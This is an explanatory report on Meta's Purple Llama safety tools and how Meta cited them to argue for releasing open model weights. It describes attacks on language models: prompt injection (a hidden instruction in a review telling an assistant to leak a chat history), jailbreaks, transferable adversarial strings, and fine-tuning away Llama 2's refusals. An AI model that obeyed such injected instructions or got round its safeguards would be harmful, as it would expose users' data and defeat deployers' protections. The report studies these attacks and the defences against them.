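# Purple Llama in Meta's public policy case for open-weight release

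## What Purple Llama is and whom its safeguards bind

Purple Llama is a collection of free safety tools and tests for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Meta launched it on 7 December 2023, mainly for users of Llama, its own family of downloadable models. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) described an "umbrella project" with two first components: Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and CyberSecEval, a benchmark for cybersecurity risks. The name comes from security practice, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both. Meta tied part of the release to the White House commitments, voluntary safety pledges it had made that July. It has since cited the tools to governments as evidence that a company can publish the inner workings of its models responsibly, but how well they support that claim depends on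 who runs them and who can choose not to.

### Weights, and why a release is final

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and a comparatively short program then uses them to turn a prompt into a response. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on machines they control and sell access through an interface, so every request goes through the company's systems. The weights of an open-weight model are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta usually calls its models "open source", but many people dispute the term because Meta withholds the training data and its Llama licences don't grant some of the rights that open-source software normally carries.

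Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Meta had counted more than 100 million downloads of Llama models when it launched Purple Llama. A downloaded copy runs without connecting to Meta, and its owner can copy it again. If researchers later find a dangerous flaw, Meta can remove the file from its site, publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but the old copies will still work. The operator of a closed model would fix the flaw on its own servers, for every customer at once.

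Open release therefore separates two roles that a closed service often combines. The model developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer runs it in a product or service and decides which safeguards surround it. (Meta's own documents usually call the deployer "the developer", which makes some of them easy to misread.)

### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour that the developer trains into a model's weights. *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3. Meta showed the model examples of safe and helpful answers to risky prompts, then had people rate competing answers and trained the model to favour the ones they preferred. It also tried to make Llama 3 less overcautious than Llama 2, so that it would refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour but would still explain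 how to kill a computer program. Because this behaviour is in the weights, every downloader receives it by default, but Meta also released a pretrained version without the fine-tuning for deployers who wanted to set their own policies. Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, including in ways that weaken or remove the refusals.

A system-level safeguard is a filter or check that runs beside the model, and it works only where the deployer installs it. It makes sense to leave this layer to deployers because a homework helper for children and a research tool for police analysts need different limits, and the model developer doesn't know about either application. Meta likewise wrote that some measures work only when the model provider applies them and others only as part of a specific application. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) accordingly put the application builder "in the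 driver seat".

The launch post recommended that deployers check all inputs and outputs against content guidelines that suit the application. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, a shorter notice of the same launch, and its *Llama Protections*, a later page for the same tools, also use the word "recommend". *Llama Protections* adds that no single guardrail prevents all risks. *Trust and Safety at Meta*, a guide from the AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta co-founded, goes further and calls model-level mitigation important but not sufficient. If that is right, the safety of an open-weight model in use depends partly on safeguards around the model that its developer can offer but cannot force deployers to use.

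Closed services, by contrast, build fixed guardrails into the interface through which customers reach the model, as Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) observed in *LlamaFirewall*, a paper on a later Purple Llama tool. They objected that customers cannot inspect or adapt these guardrails very well. This is a drawback for a bank or a hospital, but it also prevents customers with bad intentions from removing the guardrails.

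How much harm an open release does also depends on what people could do without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond closed models and existing technology. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reported a test of this risk for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta and outside experts examined whether the model helped people of low or moderate skill plan chemical or biological attacks more than the internet did, and detected no meaningful uplift. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed much the same standard in a letter quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, which said to start by asking whether a model can do more harm than information that a search engine quickly retrieves. The choice of baseline matters because a search engine returns documents, whereas a closed model may give a fuller answer but also refuses some requests and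 lets its operator ban an account. An open model's filters affect the comparison only for people who keep them switched on.

Critics of corporate AI safety work use the term "safety-washing", modeled on "greenwashing", for presenting work as a safety measure to gain trust or avoid regulation when it does little about the risk in question. The charge can apply even to a tool that does one job well, if its maker cites it as an answer to a different problem.

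### How Llama Guard handles a request

Llama Guard is a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built it from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has seven billion parameters, partly to keep running costs down. They took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write both cooperative and refusing responses. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs. It marked about half of the prompts and about half of the responses as safe, and assigned the rest to six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Biological and chemical weapons appear as examples under illegal weapons, but cyberattacks have no category of their own.

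The paper's own example shows the sequence. A user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America.

1. Before the chatbot sees the question, the deployer's software sends it to Llama Guard inside a longer instruction. The instruction contains the task (check the user's messages), the list of forbidden categories with a description of each, the conversation so far and the required form of the output. Llama Guard returns the single word "safe", since asking about a purchase breaks none of the rules.
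2. The software passes the question to the main model, which suggests going to the zoo and stealing one.
3. The software calls Llama Guard again, with the instruction reworded so that it covers the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. This time the output is "unsafe", followed on a new line by the code for criminal planning.
4. The deployer's software acts on the label. It might withhold the answer and show a stock refusal, ask the main model to try again, or alert a member of staff. It might also do nothing.

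Llama Guard only labels text. It does not control the main model, and it cannot keep a response from reaching the screen unless someone has written code to block it. As far as Inan and colleagues knew, checking user requests and model responses separately was new, because existing moderation tools did not distinguish between a user who asks for something and a system that supplies it.

The deployer also decides what counts as unsafe. Because the categories are part of the instruction, a deployer can rewrite, add or remove them, often without further training. To teach the model to classify content only by the categories it was given, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from some training examples and changed the correct label to "safe". Deployers can also adjust the strictness by setting a threshold for the probability that the model assigns to its first output word. This flexibility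 is convenient for a business with an unusual product, but it means that "runs Llama Guard" describes no fixed standard of protection. Inan and colleagues also warned of weaker coverage outside English and of attacks that could bypass the classifier.

### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval is a test for model developers and does not process users' requests. Introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), it measures a model's tendency to write insecure code for programmers with no harmful intent and its tendency to comply with explicit requests to help with a cyberattack.

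The tests for insecure code are built on a detector with 189 rules that recognise 50 standard types of weakness across eight programming languages. The detector was first run on open-source software to find real examples of risky code. Some examples became completion tests, in which the model receives the ten lines before the risky passage and continues the code. For others, a language model turned the code into a plain request for a program of the same kind. The detector then scans the tested model's output, and the score is the share of tests in which it finds no weakness.

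The cyberattack test uses 1,000 prompts, a hundred for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, a program combined them, and a language model varied the wording. The tested model answers each prompt three times. A pattern matcher identifies the refusals. One Llama model then explains what each remaining answer would mean for an attack, and another judges whether the answer would help. The score is the share of all answers judged helpful to an attack.

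Bhatt and colleagues tried this on seven models from Meta and OpenAI. On average, the models produced insecure code in 30% of tests and complied with 53% of the attack requests (52% in another passage of the paper). Models that were better at coding tended to do worse on both measures. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that models that learn more from their training code also pick up more of its insecure practices. They acknowledged that the prompts were in English, that each test allowed a single exchange, and that nobody checked whether the pieces of attack code would combine into a working attack. Joseph Spisak, a Meta product director, said at the launch that there was "no real ground truth" in model evaluation generally, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023).

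Even a perfect benchmark would not be a safeguard, because testing a model does not change how often it complies with attack requests. A developer has to use the results to change the model. Meta says it did so with Llama 3, running CyberSecEval and addressing the problems it found before release. The protection in that case comes from the extra training, which is a model-level safeguard. At the launch, Meta said it believed the tools would make models less helpful to attackers. CyberSecEval does this only indirectly, when model developers act on its results.

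*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, calls the CyberSecEval series the longest-running suite of its kind.

### Later additions

The first release left a gap around prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it will carry them out. Within a day, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes widely on language models, found that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once, and incorrectly. Meta later released tools to counter both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get round a model's safety training. The dates below come from Meta's own announcements: *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (2024) for April 2024, the post on Llama 3.1 for July 2024, and *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025)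 for April 2025.

| Date | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | Llama Guard 2 | Labels prompts and responses, using hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons |
| 18 April 2024 | Code Shield | Filters insecure code out of a model's output during use |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama Guard 3 | Labels longer conversations, in eight languages |
| 23 July 2024 | Prompt Guard | Sorts inputs into benign, injection and jailbreak |
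| 29 April 2025 | Llama Guard 4 | Labels images as well as text |
| 29 April 2025 | Prompt Guard 2 | Detects attacks more accurately, with a smaller and faster version |
| 29 April 2025 | LlamaFirewall | Coordinates several guardrails for AI agents, which act as well as answer |

New editions of CyberSecEval came out on the same three dates. The guardrails still depend on the deployer. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the newer classifier outputs only a label, "benign" or "malicious". With LlamaFirewall, as Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it, application developers assemble the checks and define what happens after a detection.

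Whom the tools protect did change. Llama Guard mostly screens out harmful answers before they reach a user. Code Shield, Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall mostly protect the deployer and its customers, for instance when a travel assistant reads a malicious review containing instructions to send a customer's chat history to a stranger. A deployer has a strong reason to install a defence against such an attack, but less reason to install a filter against its own misuse.

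### Four users of the same weights

Suppose a bank, a start-up, a hobbyist and a criminal group all download the same Llama model, in the version Meta trained to refuse dangerous requests.

A bank, for example, might build an assistant for its customers and use Llama Guard to check both prompts and responses. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, similarly has classifiers on prompts and responses, and it refuses to answer a question about how to steal money from one's boss. The bank's customers can try to fool the filter, but they cannot switch it off because it runs on machines the bank controls. The bank can switch it off at any time, and Meta would have no technical means of preventing this or even of knowing. The bank keeps the filter running because it fears its regulator and bad publicity.

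The start-up sells a similar assistant without the filter. It may have innocent reasons, since the first version of Llama Guard is a second model with seven billion parameters, and it has to run twice to check both sides of an exchange. The start-up's customers get only whatever refusals are in the model's weights. Only the start-up can add a filter, unless it rents the model from a cloud provider that imposes its own.

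A hobbyist who runs a model at home is both its deployer and its user, so no one else decides whether it runs with Llama Guard. The hobbyist can install Llama Guard and later remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Meta still releases models for this kind of use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running Meta's open-weight model of August 2026 locally for privacy, lower costs or "just hacking around".

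The criminal group has the same technical control over the model as the hobbyist because it runs the weights on its own machines. It has no reason to filter its own requests, and it can try to train the model to stop refusing them. Neither Meta nor a regulator can switch on a filter for it. If a member of the group writes to the bank's assistant instead, the bank's filter checks the message as it would any other customer's.

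## 2023: from the LLaMA leak to the Purple Llama launch

In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, the first of the Llama family, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the model's weights, which Meta granted case by case under a noncommercial licence. Early in March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Over the next nine months, US senators and the British government questioned Meta about its safeguards, and Meta made safety pledges to the White House.

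### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, its spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also tried to have copies removed. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, published a notice showing that Meta had asked for one user's copy to be taken down for copyright infringement, and that copy went offline. Such requests can get files removed from a website, but they are much less effective against BitTorrent, where people share files directly between their own computers.

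Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all" because most of the public still had no easy access to the model, while any malicious person who looked for it could find it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, wrote that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous capability. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that supporters of open research expected the leak to push developers into establishing safeguards.

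On 6 June, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they credited open models with helping researchers find and fix vulnerabilities and with keeping a few large companies from dominating the field. But they concluded that Meta appeared to have released LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment, and that it should have expected the weights to spread.

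As an example of the missing safeguards, the senators said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. They also contrasted Meta's thin documentation with the longer safety reports that OpenAI had published for its closed models. Their most general complaint was that Meta could not correct or withdraw the copies that criminals already had.

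The letter ended with nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. The senators asked what Meta had done during training to keep the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and whether it had considered offering access through an interface instead of releasing the weights. They also asked whether Meta had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. Meta could address the complaints about scams and documentation by training its next model to refuse and by publishing more about it. The complaint about control was harder to address because it would apply to any model with public weights.

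VentureBeat reported that open-source advocates saw the letter as a threat, and that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it while reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. The next month, Meta released a more capable model on more permissive terms.

### Llama 2 and the White House commitments

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial use as well as research. It had used human feedback and repeated red teaming to train the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests. It also published a research paper, a model card (a short technical description), an acceptable use policy and the first edition of its Responsible Use Guide.

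The guide divides safety work between Meta and the companies that build products on Llama 2. These companies choose a use for the model and, in the words of the August 2023 edition, "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case". The guide advises them to write a content policy, train the model further if necessary, deal with risks in inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems. Meta left this work to them partly because safety measures applied early in development can make a model perform worse. Meta supplied a filter of its own about four months after the guide recommended filtering.

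On July 21, the Biden administration announced the White House commitments, a set of eight voluntary promises. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies that made them as Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

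The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text of the commitments, limits the scope of those that mention particular models. They apply only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so those commitments did not cover it. They would apply to Meta only when it built a model more powerful than the July 2023 frontier.

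The commitments also left open whether a company should publish its weights. The third requires companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to limit access to staff whose jobs need it. It covers leaks and theft, so a company could guard its weights until release and then publish them online without breaking the commitment.

### The exchange at the Senate forum

On 13 September Zuckerberg defended open release to senators at the first AI Insight Forum, a closed-door meeting to which Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had invited technology executives and their critics. Schumer said more than two-thirds of the Senate attended (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*).

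In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, the prepared remarks that Meta published, Zuckerberg (2023) described the company as "not zealots" about open source and said it did not release everything. He argued that it was better for American companies to set the world's standard, and noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also listed Meta's safeguards: selecting the training data, red teaming, fine-tuning, and working with cloud providers that would add filters to the systems "most people will actually use". He added that Meta would reconsider if models ever came close to superintelligence.

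Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. He told the meeting that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. This account comes from a Washington Post report in the Press Herald, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Meta declined to comment to the Post. A podcast page from the center confirms that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

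Accounts of the exchange conflict. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, retelling a later Politico story, describes people in the room laughing at Harris's claim. The Post's report mentions no expert check of the instructions, and a language model can write a confidently worded recipe that would not work. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 could help anyone build a weapon.

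The Post's account of the exchange is better evidence about Llama 2's safeguards, because in it Zuckerberg did not dispute that Harris's team had removed them. He argued instead that the removal didn't matter, given what was already available on the open internet. If he was right about this marginal risk, Llama 2 was acceptable even without its refusals. If he was wrong, neither the cloud providers' filters nor Llama Guard, released three months later, would have helped, since a team running its own copy of the model doesn't have to use them.

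Sam Altman of OpenAI took a middle position when he spoke to reporters that day. He said that some open-source models were fine but that companies might not want to open-source some future ones and needed to evaluate models as they went.

### Meta's paper for the UK summit, and the executive order

The British government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November. The reply from Meta (2023), dated 20 October, is an early version of the argument the company later made with Purple Llama. Meta pointed to the papers, guides and model cards it had published and said it believed they demonstrated how companies could release open-source products "with safety in mind". The evidence at that point was mostly documents and internal testing, and the tools came later.

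Meta relied heavily on the White House commitments in this reply. It cited three of them by number and said four times, in nearly identical words, that it had joined them because they reflected an emerging consensus about things it had been building into its products for years. This implied that the commitments had required little change from Meta.

The reply gave more detail about testing before release than about what happened afterwards. Meta said it had sent Llama 2 to the DEF CON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. It had also checked whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but gave no figures. If the mitigation was fine-tuning, Meta's main method for making Llama 2 safer, it was the kind of safeguard that Harris claimed to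 have removed a month earlier.

Meta's entire answer under the heading of monitoring for patterns of misuse after deployment was "See response above." The preceding section lists feedback buttons in Meta's own apps, a form for reporting risky output from Llama 2, a programme for security bugs and an email address for reporting breaches of the licence. These channels are useful, but they work only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. The operator of a closed service can also search its own records for suspicious requests. Meta has no such records for downloaded copies, so it probably had little more to report.

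Ten days after the date on Meta's reply, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which singled out open weights for study. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reproduced the definition in its commentary. The phrase about modification matters for open models because a model that refuses dangerous requests when released could still fall into the category if its refusals are easy to remove.

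The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was big enough to qualify as a dual-use model under Executive Order 14110, but it was much less clear whether it was capable enough. The order did not restrict such models. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to consult the public on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of dual-use models with widely available weights, according to a press release on Public (2024). NTIA completed the study in July 2024. A new order rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

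### What Purple Llama offered against each commitment

When Meta launched Purple Llama on 7 December, the government had promised to examine open weights but had not decided anything. The last of Schumer's nine forums had taken place the day before, according to Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The dates alone don't show that Meta timed the release for Washington, and a classifier and a benchmark probably take longer to build than the five weeks between the executive order and the launch.

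Meta made the connection to government policy itself. Its newsroom post said the tools would "help address risks outlined in the White House commitments" and listed three functions:

- metrics for the cybersecurity risk of language models
- tools to measure how often a model suggests insecure code
- tools to evaluate models, so as to make it harder to produce malicious code or carry out cyberattacks with them.

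All three describe the CyberSecEval benchmark. Meta presented Llama Guard under a separate heading and linked it to the Responsible Use Guide instead. In the more technical launch post, Meta referred to "some risks", which is more accurate. Meta does not claim in either post that the tools fulfil any commitment.

The comparison below takes in both tools, including the one that Meta did not connect to the commitments.

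| White House commitment | What Purple Llama offered at launch |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | A cybersecurity benchmark. No tests for biological, chemical or radiological risks, tool use, self-replication or bias |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Common tests and a list of partners, which could support shared standards. No channel for warning governments |
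| 3. Protect unreleased weights from theft and insiders | Nothing |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Nothing specific, though outsiders can run the benchmark |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Nothing |
| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | Cybersecurity scores that a developer can include in a report |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | A filter that covers hateful content, with a paper on its methods. No tests of bias or privacy |
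| 8. Use advanced AI against society's greatest challenges | Nothing direct. The commitment mentions combating cyber threats, but the tools test and filter language models |

The best match is with the first commitment, under which companies would examine how a system could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". CyberSecEval's attack prompts cover part of this, though they measure how readily a model helps an attacker more than how capable it is of helping.

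None of the eight commitments mentions insecure code that a model writes for an honest programmer, though such code arguably falls under the introduction's general duty to assess cybersecurity risks. It may well be the more common problem for a company using a coding assistant, but it has little to do with the national security concerns that take up most of the first commitment.

Under the second commitment, which covers information sharing, companies agreed to develop and adopt shared standards. Meta's free, permissively licensed benchmark is a sensible contribution to that. Meta also named about 20 partners, including Microsoft and the cloud divisions of Google and Amazon, all three of which had made the same commitments. It said it was working with MLCommons and with HELM, a project that compares language models, to bring the tests into wider use. The companies also agreed to share information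 with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Publishing a test does not do this unless someone runs it and passes on the results.

Open weights help with the fourth commitment because outside researchers can examine Llama 2 without asking permission or waiting for Meta to give them an account. This advantage comes from publishing the model and would have existed without Purple Llama, which added neither a reward nor a new reporting channel.

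The scope clause further weakens the link between Purple Llama and Meta's commitments. Most of the testing and reporting promises covered only future models beyond the July 2023 frontier, while Meta offered Purple Llama for models already in circulation. This can be read in Meta's favour, since it published safety tools for models that the commitments did not cover. But the launch does not show whether Meta would keep those promises, because Llama 2 had not triggered them.

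Meta itself linked its work to the commitments, and the launch material shows no sign of a government endorsement. Meta's two posts quote no officials, and the Axios report on the launch mentions no White House response. An entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools largely repeats Meta's announcement, so it is not an endorsement either.

### First reactions

Axios nevertheless placed the release in the context of government pressure. To explain why the launch mattered, it first noted that the White House had urged AI companies to do more on safety and had put some requirements into the executive order. It said officials worried that chatbots and open models such as Llama 2 would lead to dangerous misuse. Axios also mentioned the Responsible Use Guide and reported that unnamed critics considered it insufficient for managing misuse of an open model "in the wild". SiliconANGLE (2023), a trade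 publication, stayed closer to Meta's account, in which the company was taking responsibility and inviting others to cooperate.

A month before the launch, the think tank New America published *Responsible Use* (2023), which looked more closely at Meta's approach. It was favorable to open models and found the Llama 2 guide thoughtful. Its main reservation was that Meta placed "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers", and that even well-meaning developers might struggle because the guide was too vague. It recommended adding worked examples and clearer pointers to the technical documentation.

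New America gave the example of a chatbot that helps students compare colleges. If its builders removed all violent language from the underlying model to prevent violent answers, the model would be unable to recognise a violent question. Filtering at a later stage avoids this problem, although the right filter depends on the product. New America suggested that builders define the task narrowly, so that the chatbot could reject any question not about higher education.

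Llama Guard was a good answer to part of this criticism. Builders who had been told to filter inputs and outputs now had a working classifier, with categories they could rewrite for a college or a hospital. CyberSecEval similarly turned a general warning about cyber risk into a repeatable test. The reservation about trust remained, because Meta still relied on the same builders to install the filter and respond to what it found. New America thought this was a lot to ask of them, but not too much. That is a reasonable view of companies that want to act responsibly, which were the guide's audience.

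The programmer Simon Willison objected to Purple Llama's priorities. He thought protection against prompt injection was far more important than preventing insecure code or help for attackers. The only mention of prompt injection he had found, in the Responsible Use Guide, described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which is closer to a jailbreak.

The confusion matters in practice because a builder who thinks of prompt injection as rude or forbidden requests will look for the attack in the wrong place. Llama Guard's six harm categories did not include prompt injection, and an email can hide an instruction to forward private files without containing anything violent, hateful or sexual. The first White House commitment had asked companies to pay attention to "system interaction and tool use", which is where such attacks do the most damage. Willison suspected that Meta had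 said so little about prompt injection because its researchers, like everyone else, did not yet know how to fix it.

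## March 2024: how Meta used the tools in its submission to NTIA

On 21 February 2024 NTIA opened the public consultation that Executive Order 14110 had called for. In its announcement, NTIA (2024) noted that people who have a model's weights can adapt it more easily and may remove its safeguards in the process. The request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contains nine main questions and about 40 sub-questions. In two sub-questions that bear directly on Purple Llama, NTIA asks whether there are effective safeguards for models whose weights are already widely available, and whether anyone can regain control of such weights or limit their use.

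NTIA (2024) set a deadline of 27 March for submissions. In its 48-page submission, Meta answered NTIA's questions on definitions, risks, benefits, safety testing, legal issues and governance, and repeatedly emphasized the value of open models for American companies and foreign policy. It named its safety tools in only four passages, none of them in the executive summary or the seven recommendations at the end. Bastian's news summary, *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, also omits the tools. But Meta's case against restrictions relies on the claim that it releases models responsibly, and the tools are its main example of something a deployer can install.

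### The argument step by step

Meta spread its claims over an introduction, its answers to NTIA's questions and its recommendations. Put in order, with the printed page numbers, they run as follows:

1. Weights comparable to those of today's closed models will become widely available anyway (pages 11 and 12).
2. Closed models are not reliably secure, because their weights can leak and people can get round the safeguards on their interfaces (pages 4, 11 and 15).
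3. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't make a model inherently safer, and policy should aim at responsible deployment instead of at whether a company releases weights (pages 4, 12 and 44).
4. Meta equips deployers to act responsibly, with documentation, licence terms and free safety tools (pages 3, 10, 32 and 35).
5. The government should therefore keep restrictions on open models to a minimum (page 47).

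In the body of its submission (pages 4 and 12), Meta asked for a focus on "the responsible deployment of all models", but in the recommendations (page 47) it asked for a focus on "the responsible development of all AI models". Deployment is mostly the deployer's job, but Meta develops its models itself, and doing that responsibly could include deciding not to release one. Meta did not explain the change, which may just be loose drafting.

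Meta also made a case from the national interest, which did not depend on whether Llama Guard worked. When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that the most severe would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries invested in them. It cited American rules on 5G standards as a precedent. Those rules had made some US companies wary of taking part and, in Meta's account, helped Huawei to dominate the market.

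### Would comparable weights spread anyway?

On page 11 Meta wrote that open models would match and exceed closed ones, and that "there is no empirical evidence or reason to believe otherwise". Its example was Llama 2, which outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 was no longer the strongest closed model, since the White House commitments had listed GPT-4 among the most powerful models eight months earlier. The comparison shows that an open model could overtake an older closed one, but not how long closed models keep their lead.

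NTIA had asked about that lead, the time between the deployment of a closed model and of an open model with similar performance. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. It then listed variables, such as the complexity of the application and the experience of the team, that mostly affect how quickly a company can build a product on an open model. This doesn't answer NTIA's question, which matters for policy because if open models trail by two years, a restriction could give governments and software companies two years to prepare, even if it could not keep the capability out of circulation permanently.

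The spread of weights also depends partly on Meta, whose main example was its own model. But in a footnote on page 20, Meta listed four strong foreign models, from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and described the last two as open source. Those two are reasonable evidence that capable weights would have spread without Meta, although the footnote relies largely on the makers' own claims about performance.

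### Are closed models any safer?

Meta wrote that closed models create an "illusion of security". It pointed to leaks, insider attacks and the arrest that month of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. It did not mention the leak of its own LLaMA a year earlier, which would have been a good example of how hard it is to restrict access to weights.

Meta cited a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, on strings of text that make models ignore their safety training, to show that the safeguards on closed interfaces can fail. NTIA had cited the same paper in its request for comment to support the view that open models help people attack proprietary ones, because the attacks transferred from open models to closed ones such as ChatGPT. The paper therefore supports Meta's claim, but it also suggests that open releases are part of the reason closed safeguards can fail.

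An open release also makes the weights public with certainty, whereas a closed model may never leak. Meta acted as though secrecy has some value. It promised to restrict access to its unreleased frontier weights to staff who needed them. It had also withheld the weights of Audiobox, a model that generates audio, because people might use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper, but gave the model only to a small group of researchers. On page 8 Meta accepted that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the advice that policy should not focus on whether a company releases weights.

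The same tension appears in the guidance that Meta recommended to NTIA as a basis for common standards. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, civil society groups and experts, produced the guidance with Meta's help. Meta called it "one of the most comprehensive, nuanced, and inclusive frameworks" of its kind, a phrase taken almost word for word from a message of support in a press release from the partnership. Meta quoted the next sentence of that message and credited it to Joelle Pineau, who was both Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the partnership's board.

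Partnership on AI's *Model Deployment Guidance* (2023), however, recommends staged releases and restricted access for frontier models until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. A later version, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), offers a framework for openly releasing "advanced" models, while its two frameworks for frontier models cover restricted release and closed deployment. Llama 2 was not a frontier model, so Meta could release it without going against this advice, but the guidance still treats the release of weights as an important decision in itself.

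Meta's case is better when it asks how much risk open weights add. For this it cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper that counts Pineau among its co-authors. Their method for assessing marginal risk has six steps:

- Name the threat and the people behind it.
- Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
- Describe the existing defences.
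- Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
- Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Meta applied the idea to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to obtain passwords or install malicious code. Phishing long predates language models, and the harm occurs only when someone acts on the email. Meta therefore argued for defences such as multifactor authentication, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. This is a fair use of the method, and Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that email filters can catch phishing from either source.

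Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce, people could easily get round the guardrails, and there were already documented victims. This finding counts against a general request to minimise restrictions on open models, though not against Llama 2, which generates text. Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had not fully analysed the risk. This leaves the size of many marginal risks unknown, and they did not treat the gaps as proof of safety.

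### The four mentions of the tools

| Printed page | Tool | How Meta used it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama Guard | As an example of an open safeguard that makes systems safer | Introduction |
| 14 | Purple Llama | As tooling that improved because of feedback from the community | Answer on how the risks of open and closed weights compare |
| 32 | CyberSecEval and Llama Guard | As a benchmark for cyber risks and a filter for inputs and outputs | Answer on which evaluations help to judge a release |
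| 35 | The Purple Llama suite | As a mitigation that Meta can improve after a release | Answer on regaining control of released weights |

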